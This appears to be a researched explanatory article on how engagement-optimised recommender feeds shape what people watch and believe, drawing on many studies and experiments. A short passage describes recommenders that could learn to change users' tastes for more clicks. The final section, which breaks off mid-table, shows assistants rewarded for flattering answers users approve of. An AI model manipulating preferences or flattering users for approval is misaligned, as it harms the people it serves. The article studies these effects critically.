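People may also stay on a platform because others do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) offered American college students money to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts, and varied whether other students would deactivate theirs too. According to a 2023 summary of the study, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users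 and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off if the platform had not existed.

Students without accounts were also willing to pay for others to leave the platforms, giving up $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's brief on the study. A standard measure of consumer benefit would miss this, because it counts only what a product is worth to its users and holds everyone else's behaviour fixed.

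The earlier model shows how this can mislead a platform. Suppose the woman's friends start spending their evenings on the app. An evening without it is then worth half as much to her, so *W* falls from 1 to 0.5. With the numbers in the first row, the app's net value to her rises from 10 to 15, even though the videos are no better and her evenings without the app are worse. She is less likely to leave, and a platform that took her staying as approval would conclude that it was serving her better.

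The study covered college students, who may feel more pressure than most people to be where their friends are. The effect should also be weaker for services that people use alone. Someone who stops using ChatGPT doesn't miss party invitations, so continuing to use it is better evidence that the person finds it worthwhile. It still doesn't show that every extra message was worthwhile.

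## How does the loop change what people see and want?

Over months, a feedback loop can narrow a person's feed in two ways. The system may show a kind of video so rarely that it never gets evidence the person would enjoy it. Or the videos it does show may change the person's tastes, so the feed matches a preference it helped to create. Showing a wider range of videos can correct the system's mistake about what the person likes, but it may do little about a taste that has already changed, and in some models it speeds up the change.

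### Mistakes that go uncorrected

Suppose the woman who likes cooking videos would also click on 35% of pottery videos. The recommender has shown her only 20 of them and she clicked on five, so it estimates her click rate at 25%. A result that low would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The recommender has correctly estimated her click rate for cooking videos at 30%. If it always shows the topic with the higher estimate, it will show cooking every time. It then collects no more data on pottery, so that estimate stays at 25%.

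If the system instead overestimated her interest in pottery, it would show her pottery videos, she would ignore most of them, and the estimate would soon fall. A system that never explores therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates.

Enough exploration fixes this. After *n* trial showings, the standard error of the estimated click rate (the typical size of its error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the true rate. With 50 showings it is about 0.07, which is larger than the 0.05 gap between pottery and cooking, and pottery would still look no better than cooking in roughly a quarter of such trials. With 500 showings the standard error is about 0.02, and this would happen in about 1% of trials.

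The platform loses clicks when it tests a topic that the user likes less than her usual videos. If her true click rate for pottery were 0.20, 500 pottery videos would bring about 50 fewer clicks than 500 cooking videos, and the platform has thousands of other topics to test. Real recommenders need fewer trials because they also learn from people with similar histories, but this helps only if the system has shown pottery to enough of those people.

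### When tastes follow the feed

So far the woman's tastes have stayed the same. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models tastes that change. A user's interest in each item or topic can be any number, positive or negative. At zero, the chance of a click is 50%, and it rises with interest. A click usually raises the interest by a small step, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same step.

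Suppose a click raises a user's interest by 0.01 and a showing without a click lowers it by 0.01. A user with an interest of 1 has a 73% chance of clicking, so their interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing. An interest of −1 falls at the same rate. Mild likes therefore tend to become strong ones, and mild dislikes tend to become aversions.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests *degenerate* if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. Degeneracy is weak if an interest may return between excursions, and strong if it eventually moves away without returning. Weak degeneracy requires little more than some chance of a rise when the interest is above a certain threshold and some chance of a fall when it is below. An interest that fluctuates and usually returns to normal can meet this condition, so strong degeneracy is the more worrying result. Strong degeneracy also requires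 that each step is limited in size and that, far from the middle, the average step points outwards and exceeds some fixed minimum.

Whether real people meet these conditions is a question about psychology. A simpler version of the model shows how much depends on it:

interest after a showing = (1 + k) × interest before

If *k* is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to about 2.6 after ten showings. If *k* is −0.1, as for someone who tires of a topic, it shrinks to about 0.35. The theory does not predict which case is more common. In this theory, the recommender can speed up or slow down the drift but does not determine its direction.

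In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, five recommenders each chose from 100 items and showed the user five at a time for 5,000 steps. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks, and one that chose at random was slowest. Better prediction, which engineers normally regard as progress, therefore sped up the drift.

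A little exploration, in the form of random noise, sped up the drift under the all-knowing recommender, because chance led it to items whose appeal grew faster than that of the items it ranked highest at first. More noise slowed the drift again. The most reliable protection was a steady supply of new items, because the system then did not have to show any one item indefinitely. Video platforms have plenty of new items, but if the woman is interested in illness as a topic, new videos about illness would not protect her.

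In this model, a reaction to one item gives no information about similar items, though real recommenders depend on such similarities. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) accounts for them by modelling a system that uses lists of numbers to score items, as the retrieval step of a feed does. The paper assumes that users like high-scoring items slightly more than the system predicts and low-scoring items slightly less. For example, if the system predicts a 62% chance that a user will like a video, the actual chance is 69% for a user with the lowest sensitivity simulated. The system raises its prediction in response to the extra likes, and the user's chance of liking the video then rises above the new prediction.

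Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this process has only one resting point, a user with no preferences at all. Anyone who starts with a slight preference moves away from it, and the numbers that describe the user grow in overall magnitude at every step. The proof requires only mild variety among the items, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the user's real liking is beyond the system's prediction at every step, so the prediction can never catch up.

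In their simulations, removing most of the problematic content did not protect the users most drawn to it. They created 100,000 items, 1% of them problematic, and a user inclined to like the problematic ones. The system showed this user more and more problematic items, even when they cut the share of such items in the catalogue to 0.1%. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones led to them.

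Facebook tested a more personal remedy on 74,000 users. Videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow, had averaged over 25% of what these users saw in a week. For three weeks, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for half of these users and left the other half's feeds unchanged. The first group saw less and less of the material compared with the second, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Facebook took this as a sign that users had a better experience.

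The experiment shows that the feed had been giving these people too much of the material even for the goal of keeping them engaged, but not that their tastes had changed. They may never have wanted so many of these videos, and the system may have given too much weight to a few pauses. To detect a change in taste, researchers would have had to measure what the same people wanted before and after months of exposure.

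### Systems that gain by changing tastes

In these models, the recommender changes people's tastes by accident, but a system that plans ahead could gain from changing them. Suppose the woman will be shown 20 more videos this evening. She clicks on 40% of cooking videos, so showing her only those would bring eight clicks. Five videos about a celebrity feud would bring only half a click, but would interest her enough to click on 60% of the next fifteen, for a total of 9.5 clicks. A system that maximises the next click would choose cooking, while one trained to maximise clicks over the whole evening could learn to start with the feud. Nobody has to intend this, since the training rewards whatever sequence brings the most clicks.

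*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) proposes a way to detect such behaviour before a system goes live. Carroll and colleagues train a model of how users' preferences change, use it to predict the changes a new recommender would cause, and compare these with "safe shifts". The baselines for comparison include the user's initial preferences and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. Designers can then penalise the recommender during training for moving people too far from these baselines. In simulation, the penalised systems stayed significantly closer to safe shifts than the unpenalised ones.

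Neither baseline is neutral. A person who learns to love jazz has moved away from her starting preferences and may be glad of it, and a random feed also influences people. The method also needs a model of how preferences lead to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth to check this model against. Predicting clicks well is some evidence that the model is right, but two different accounts of what a person wants can predict the same clicks.

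Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, reach a stronger conclusion about the recommender's role than Jiang and colleagues. The people in their model have inner beliefs that anchor their opinions, and without a recommender the opinions settle down. The recommender earns a reward for showing people views that match their own and pays penalties for other effects. Leaving out one of the penalties for simplicity, the problem is well behaved if

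P + D > E² / 4X

where *E* is the weight on engagement, *P* penalises extreme opinions, *D* penalises moving people away from the opinions they would otherwise hold, and *X* penalises strong recommendations. Because *E* is squared, a designer who doubles the weight on engagement needs four times the penalties on the left to keep the same guarantee. If the condition fails, the best strategy by the recommender's own measure may be one that drives opinions to ever greater extremes. It does not always come to that, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

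In this model, the recommender can destabilise opinions that would be stable without it, whereas in the model of Jiang and colleagues the instability is already in the user. The two would be hard to tell apart from click data alone.

### More variety for each person, less for everyone

A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making the market as a whole less varied. Suppose four people each have a different favourite tea, and each buys ten packets of it and nothing else. A shop then recommends the same coffee to all of them, and each now buys five packets of tea and five of coffee. Each person buys two products instead of one, but coffee has gone from no sales to half of all sales, and each tea's share has fallen from a quarter to an eighth.

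Researchers call this pattern the diversity paradox. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated it with eight recommenders, set up using the real purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The simulation covered two years of choices and retrained the recommenders every month on what the simulated users had chosen. An *adoption rate* between 0 and 1 set how often a user picked from the recommender's top 20 items instead of choosing independently.

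The study measured diversity by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few. At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly. The effect was mild on Amazon and strong on Last.fm.

Collective diversity, by contrast, generally fell on Amazon as adoption rose. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. In one comparison, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. With three of the recommenders, the overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption. On Last.fm, which has far more items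 per user, the collective changes were small.

People's consumption can become more even without their discovering anything new. The individual measure covers only items the user has already consumed, so a user who splits their plays equally between two artists gets a perfect score, higher than one who plays fifty artists unevenly. With the recommender SpectralCF on Last.fm, listeners mostly redistributed their time among artists they already knew, but a simpler recommender, ItemKNN, brought new listeners to little-known artists.

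Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each simulation over time and found that individual diversity fell at every adoption rate. They conclude that the apparent gain in diversity is illusory, because recommendations raise its starting level but the loop then reduces it. However, diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignore the recommender completely, so the decline must come at least partly from how the simulated users choose for themselves. When they choose independently, 40% of their options are things they have bought or played often before, 40% are popular items and 20% are new to them. With that mix, they would probably settle into habits even without a recommender.

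Other simulations assume even simpler users. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, May 2026) simulates users who, in every round, pick one of 30 recommended items at random and rate it around 4 out of 5. They nearly always like what they get, never change their tastes and never leave. Some of the recommenders still reduced diversity and increasingly favoured popular items. This shows that the algorithms can cause concentration even when users have no bias towards popular items. But such a simulation can't show how much of the concentration on a real platform comes from the algorithm.

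### The sleep reminder that kept people up

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers, in a friendly tone, that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses what happened.

The campaign ran as a randomised experiment from 29 April to 6 May, with 10% of the platform's registered users in the treatment group and the rest in the control group. When a treated user opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos. This made a reminder more likely to reach the feed but did not guarantee it, and the bonus stopped once the user had received one. Users on this platform get about 400 videos a day, so the campaign deliberately changed at most one of them.

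Luo and colleagues studied 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day. During the campaign, 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group received a reminder. Compared with the control group, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall.

The estimated effect on people who received a reminder because of the experiment is much larger, an increase of about 93% in night use. But that percentage is relative to the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night that week. People who could receive a reminder already used the app at night, so the increase was smaller relative to their own habits.

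Some of the effect outlasted the campaign. Night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week afterward and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Total use remained a little under 1% higher for six weeks, though several of those weekly estimates are only marginally significant. After that, the difference was too small to detect.

Two checks suggest that the experiment worked as designed. The campaign did not affect people who never used the app at night, or the time people spent on live streams, which the feed's ranking does not control. The reminders may have helped people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign. Among them, night use was slightly lower in the treatment group than in the control group, though the difference is only marginally significant.

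Luo and colleagues explain the rise as *forced exploration*, a larger-scale version of the pottery problem. The platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it received little data that could correct the estimate. In their model, the system changes its policy only if the new evidence is strong enough to justify the effort of updating.

Suppose the right share of such content for a user is 0.9, but the system estimates it at 0.5 and ignores any revision smaller than 0.1. Ordinary feedback might move the estimate a tenth of the way to the right share, to 0.54, and the system would ignore the change. If the campaign's more informative data moved the estimate halfway, to 0.70, the system would update, and the feed would stay different after the bonus ended.

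Changes in the treated users' feeds offer some support. After the campaign, their feeds contained relatively more videos about games, anime, sports and celebrities, and fewer about books, cars and farming. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain the most. In most categories, users also watched a slightly larger share of what the feed offered, which Luo and colleagues attribute to better matching within each category.

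However, the shifts were small. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, a larger relative increase than for celebrity entertainment itself, which is odd if the system had mainly detected a taste for celebrities. The theory also predicts that the feed changes most for users whose tastes the system could not predict confidently. The estimates roughly fit this prediction, with the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but none of the differences between the groups is statistically significant.

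Several other explanations are possible. The simplest is that people like celebrities. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a break reminder works because it is dull, but a friendly message from a film star may not be dull. The videos may also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. Luo and colleagues argue against this because viewers became more willing to watch nearly every kind of video, with no clear link to celebrities. They can't rule out that the videos made people fonder of the platform in general, although the lack of any effect on live streams counts against it.

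Habit could account for the persistence. A few late nights can shift a person's bedtime, and Allcott and colleagues found that a temporary change in social media use could still affect use six weeks later. Later hours might also explain the new mix of videos. People may watch more gaming and anime at three in the morning than at breakfast, and the platform's ranking takes the time of day into account. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help test this explanation.

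The random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign increased late-night use. The evidence that the algorithm's learning sustained the increase is only suggestive, because Luo and colleagues could not see the model's internal estimates. They also did not survey users, so they don't know whether people enjoyed the extra videos or regretted them. If the system learned from the campaign, it may also have changed the control group's feeds, because both groups share the same models. In that case the true effects are larger than the measured ones.

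The case is awkward for anyone who wants to build healthier feeds. A company would call the campaign a success whether it measured engagement or counted only how many people had received a reminder.

### Experiments that found little change

Political attitudes seem hard to change through recommendations. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a website that looked like YouTube. They altered the recommendations to imitate filter bubbles and rabbit holes, for example by offering some people more partisan videos, and then surveyed participants' views. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect.

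This is good evidence against the idea that one evening of slanted recommendations turns people into extremists. It is weaker evidence about months of use, since participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, with a step of 0.01 and a starting interest of 1, ten showings raise the chance of a click from 73% to 74%, which an experiment could easily miss, while a thousand raise it above 99%. So a short experiment would find almost nothing whether or not the model is right about the long run.

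Another study of YouTube looked at what people watch rather than what they think. Its co-author Manoel Ribeiro said that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than people typically watch (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). That suggests much of the demand for such videos comes from viewers themselves. But viewers do not follow recommendations at random. Someone who always picks the most extreme of ten suggestions may end up watching quite different videos, and the few people who do so could matter more than the average.

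Experiments on entertainment have found clearer effects. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify that compared two versions of a shelf called "Podcasts to try", which always appeared in the second slot of the app's home page. The researchers measured how many podcasts people streamed, how varied each person's choices were and how people reached each podcast. The last measure helps show whether the shelf changed only what people played from it or also what they looked for elsewhere in the app.

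Barlacchi and colleagues cite the experiment among studies in which recommendations reduced the diversity of what people listened to. Their own simulation of music listeners suggested that people who rely more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly. The two results do not contradict each other, because they concern different products and measures. But the experiment deserves more weight on how people respond to recommendations, because it observed real listeners.

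These findings are compatible with the sleep-reminder experiment. A feed can quickly change which videos people watch and how late they watch them, but their politics also depend on family, friends and years of experience. The attitude studies also tested only one link in the loop, from what people see to what they think.

### Users who train the algorithm

Nearly all of these models treat a click as a sign of what the user thinks of the item. But many people also click with their future recommendations in mind, as Cen and colleagues found in their music-player experiment.

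Such behaviour can cause a mistake that exploration does not correct. Suppose the woman enjoys pottery videos but fears that her feed will fill up with them, as it once did with videos about illness. She ignores some that she would like to watch, so her click rate is 0.25 instead of 0.35. After 500 trial showings, the system has a precise estimate of 0.25 and wrongly infers that she prefers cooking. More showings would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal that she prefers pottery.

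Strategic clicks can also look like a change in taste. If a user hears that the app pays close attention to skips and starts skipping more carefully, her record will show her interests shifting within days, even though they haven't changed. A penalty on preference shifts, as Carroll and colleagues propose, could then keep the feed from adapting just when she is trying to correct it. Strategic clicking can also reduce the harm. In the models of Jiang and Kalimeris, the user drifts along with the feed and never pushes back, but a real person who notices a topic taking over can start skipping it before the interest grows. How well this works depends on whether the person understands the algorithm correctly.

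## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

Researchers can ask people whether they wanted the posts they responded to, which a log can't show. The two main methods have been to ask people to judge posts one at a time, and to change a person's whole feed for weeks and then survey them about use, well-being and opinions.

### An audit of Twitter, tweet by tweet

In early 2023, Twitter's default feed ranked tweets by predicted engagement. Users could switch to a reverse-chronological feed of tweets from the accounts they followed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two feeds for 806 American users.

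Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked feed and covered the page so they could not read the tweets in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets together, in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author was and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent. The study has 1,730 completed surveys, some of them from people who took part more than once that February.

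The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers vary. A positive number means the average was higher in the engagement-ranked feed.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-ranked feed also contained more hostility from one political side towards the other (*out-group animosity*, +0.24 SD). Its tweets made readers feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08 SD). Readers felt happier after reading the ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since a company that tests its feed for retention should favour posts that leave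 people in a good mood, so that they come back.

People wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, but wanted the political ones less. Both differences are modest. With "yes" scored as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the standard deviation can't exceed 1, so the overall difference of 0.06 SD is equivalent to at most six tweets in a hundred moving up one step, for instance from "indifferent" to "yes". The difference for political tweets is equivalent to at most 18 in a hundred moving down one step. Since people wanted the political tweets less, the small overall advantage must come from the nonpolitical tweets or from a different mix of political and nonpolitical tweets.

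The audit shows that engagement ranking favours angry political tweets that readers respond to but would rather not see. It doesn't show that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so a company looking only at time spent would have missed that readers didn't want those political tweets.

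The chronological comparison rules out the explanation that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts, since participants followed the same accounts in both cases. But the two lists shared an average of 2.35 tweets, so the comparison understates how much the remaining tweets differed. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in a large national survey. Some may have tired of answering questions about twenty tweets, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed their attention checks.

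X has since replaced the ranking system the audit studied, but the new one still adds up predicted actions, so it could produce the same kind of mismatch. Someone would have to repeat the audit to find out how large the mismatch is now.

### A timeline made from the answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline. They ranked the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, with those marked "yes" first, then "indifferent", then "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random.

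Tweets in this timeline expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in the engagement-ranked feed. They were also less partisan and showed less out-group animosity, but almost entirely because the timeline dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common in both. The study found no evidence that this timeline improved readers' feelings about the other side more than the engagement-ranked feed did.

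Ranking by stated preferences may therefore give people a calmer feed in which they hear less from those they disagree with. Readers lose little if the feed drops insults, but more if it also drops civil arguments for policies they oppose. The audit can't distinguish these cases well, because the twenty tweets may have included few civil ones from the other side, and engagement ranking had chosen about half of the twenty.

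The effect may also differ between political groups and other kinds of group. An earlier Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, defined groups by race or religion. In that study, engagement ranking increased people's exposure to their own group and ranking by stated preferences reduced it, possibly because people favour their own race or religion on impulse but favour their own political side deliberately as well. If so, asking people to reflect would correct the racial or religious bias but not the political one.

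In the audit, a small change to the rule, breaking ties in favor of the least hostile tweets instead of at random, greatly reduced out-group hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side than the other feeds did. If a reader marks seven tweets "yes", eight "indifferent" and five "no", the seven take the first places and three of the eight fill the rest. Choosing the three least hostile still gives the reader every tweet they asked for. Because people are indifferent to many tweets, a platform has room to pursue other aims.

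The third timeline is less convincing as evidence that such a feed would satisfy people. The researchers ranked it using participants' stated preferences, so it scores well on that measure by construction. Participants had also read every tweet before the ranking was done, whereas a real feed would have to predict their answers, as it now predicts likes. Nobody in the study used the new timeline for even a day.

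### Switching the whole feed

Chronological feeds have been a standard comparison since Twitter introduced ranking in 2016. Twitter kept a randomly chosen group of accounts on the old feed, with nearly 2 million active daily, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). That study found that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. It measured whose tweets gained reach, but not whether readers were pleased to see them.

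During the 2020 US election, academics led by Andrew Guess worked with Meta to switch some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political posts, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. Many people took this as evidence that ranking has little influence on politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the experiment tested only what happens when someone turns the algorithm off. Any lasting effects of the algorithm may already have been in place and may have survived the switch.

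They therefore tested switching feeds in both directions on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. At the start, 76% of participants used the default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey included some who had switched in each direction and others who had kept their usual feed and served as controls.

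| Effect, in SD | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithm used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. The switch also made them more likely to favour Republican policy priorities, to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and to view Ukraine's president unfavourably. Their party loyalties did not change, nor did their *affective polarisation*, the difference between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one.

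The algorithm thus increased use without measurably improving or harming people's well-being. This is weak evidence about satisfaction with the feed, because the well-being questions were about satisfaction with life, which depends on work, health and family. Even a much better selection of posts might not affect the answers. Unlike participants in the Twitter audit, those in this experiment were not asked to rate individual posts.

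### Why switching off did not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues found that the accounts people followed probably explain the asymmetry. Participants who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Their chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of participants who had never switched. Participants who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed, so the accounts it had led them to follow remained in their feeds.

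Following an account is more deliberate than lingering over a post, so the new followers of these activists had, in a sense, asked to see more of them. But the algorithm had first shown them the activists, so their choice was partly a result of the loop. This also complicates the Twitter audit, because years of ranked tweets had helped shape whom people followed, and therefore what appeared in their chronological feeds. If the ranking had led someone to follow angry accounts, their chronological feed would be angrier too, and the audit would understate the algorithm's influence.

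The asymmetry might also reflect differences between the two groups of users. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who change a default may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as reacting more strongly to unfamiliar posts. A lack of participants doesn't explain why switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, because that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other.

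### What a chronological feed is a test of

Switching X from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changes which posts people see as well as their order. In the first 100 posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected under each setting, news organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. Entertainment accounts had a larger share in the algorithmic feed (52%, compared with 42%), and its average post had nearly five times as many likes. The algorithmic feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If a person uses X less after the switch, they may miss the entertainment, dislike the extra news or run out of interesting posts sooner.

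Chronological order is also not a neutral standard of what people want, because it favours accounts that post often. Someone who follows a close friend and a newspaper may see forty headlines for each message from the friend, though they would give up most of the headlines to be sure of seeing the message. A ranked feed could suit this person better than a chronological one and still fall well short of what they would choose. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about feeds that rank by something other than engagement.

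These experiments also switch a few thousand people while everyone else stays on the old feed, so writers keep producing whatever the old algorithm rewards, and participants keep seeing it. If everybody switched, angry posts might bring their authors less attention, and some authors might write fewer of them.

In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated part of such a general switch. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, with separate parameters for what users saw and how they responded. In the simulation, giving everyone a chronological feed modestly reduced retweeting, spread each user's attention over more accounts and made the audiences of different accounts overlap more. An experiment that measures users one by one would not detect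 the change in overlap.

But the model treats the leaders' posts as fixed, so it can't show whether politicians would write differently. In the model, users also never retweet an account they had not retweeted the month before. That leaves out the behaviour that seems to have mattered on X, where people found new accounts and kept following them.

### Relevant videos and regretted evenings

Even careful questions about each post may not reveal that someone regrets the whole session. A person may rate every cooking video as relevant and still wish, like the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that they had stopped sooner.

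Some people may also find it harder to stop than others. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for example, often affects impulse control. Khan, Knijnenburg and Dixon interviewed six people with ADHD for *Evaluating ADHD Users’ Experience with Commercial Recommender Systems*. Interviews can reveal reasons that a relevance rating misses, but six people are too few to show how common each reason is. A direct test would ask people with and without ADHD at the start of a session how long they meant to stay, record how long they stayed, and ask about regret the next morning. If people with ADHD overran their plans by more, that would suggest they had more difficulty stopping. If both groups overran equally but one regretted it more, the difference would more likely come from how they judge themselves. Someone whose parents and teachers always complained about wasted time might regret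 half an hour that another person would consider a normal break.

### What a survey answer leaves out

People are in a different state of mind when they answer a survey than when they scroll. The Twitter participants earned $10 for considering tweets one by one for about half an hour. That may bring their answers closer to what they want on reflection, or it may make them more high-minded than they are when scrolling. Judging whether a tweet is hostile could itself make someone less willing to ask for more like it.

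A feed that learns from surveys also depends heavily on which question its designers choose. A person who wants "tweets like this" may mean the author, the subject or the joke, and the answer doesn't show how many they want. During her friend's illness, the woman might have truthfully said yes to a patient's diary because she wanted one a day. A feed that then showed her thirty would have given her too many. Her answer would also have been out of date once her friend recovered. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta instead ask whether people intend to return to the platform for similar content. Someone might answer yes to that about a celebrity feud they are ashamed of following.

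Broad questions have the opposite weakness, since people may not notice or report large changes. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes an experiment that assigned Twitter users a week of algorithmic timelines and a week of chronological ones. The news they saw changed quickly and substantially, and their behaviour showed that they were sensitive to its political slant. Yet their reported views of the platform and its news stayed largely the same. They may have been indifferent, or a week may be too short to change opinions formed over years of use.

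The timing of a question may also explain why studies disagree about political hostility. In the Twitter audit, people reported how they felt about their opponents immediately after each tweet, and the audit found that ranked tweets made those feelings worse. In the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, people answered questions about the parties in general after weeks of use, and the experiments found no effect. Annoyance at a tweet may fade by the next day, or it may add up too slowly for a seven-week experiment to detect.

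### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the woman watches a patient's video diary to the end at midnight. The log records a completed view. If researchers survey her about the video the next day, she may say she doesn't want more like it but be unable to explain why she watched. If they move her to a chronological feed, the diary disappears, but so do the recipes from cooks she doesn't follow. She might then use the app less because she misses the recipes, and the log would make it look as if she had wanted the diary.

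An experiment can avoid this confusion by changing only one kind of post. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) did so with posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between the parties. A browser extension left participants' feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it moved such posts down for some people and added or raised them for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Participants answered short surveys within the feed and further questions after the experiment.

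Unlike the whole-feed switches, this experiment affected how people felt about the opposing party. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds others, and it also changes the supply of news and entertainment, so it can hide an effect that a narrower change reveals. The result still shows only how hostile posts affect people, not whether people want to see them. Researchers could use the same method to rank lower only the posts that each person's earlier answers suggest they don't want. If people then used the app less but said some weeks later that they preferred the new feed, usage and stated preference would clearly conflict. If they used it just as much, the platform would have been showing them unwanted posts without even benefiting itself.

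## What do assistants learn from users' approval?

Suppose the woman asks an AI assistant whether she should surprise her recovering friend with a visit and a pot of soup. The assistant could call it a wonderful idea, or it could suggest phoning first because the friend may still be too tired. She may then press thumbs up or thumbs down, ask for another answer, keep chatting, or come back the next day. A developer can use any of these reactions to change the assistant, though the woman may approve of an answer that doesn't help her.

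### How a reaction reaches the model

Some effects of a user's reaction involve no training. If she writes "I was hoping you'd say yes", the assistant may soften its next reply because its input includes the earlier conversation. An assistant with a memory feature may also store a note that she likes encouragement and use it the following week. Neither effect changes the model's weights, so other users' answers stay the same. Deleting the note removes its effect. Li and colleagues point out that mistaken assumptions can persist in memory as well as useful preferences.

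Training on a user's reaction changes the model's weights, which changes the answers everyone gets. According to OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's training, its engineers first train a model on examples of good responses. The model then writes responses to many prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

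The result depends on how much each signal counts. In this invented example, the reward is a quality score plus *w* times the chance of a thumbs up:

| Answer | Quality | Chance of thumbs up | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful idea" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
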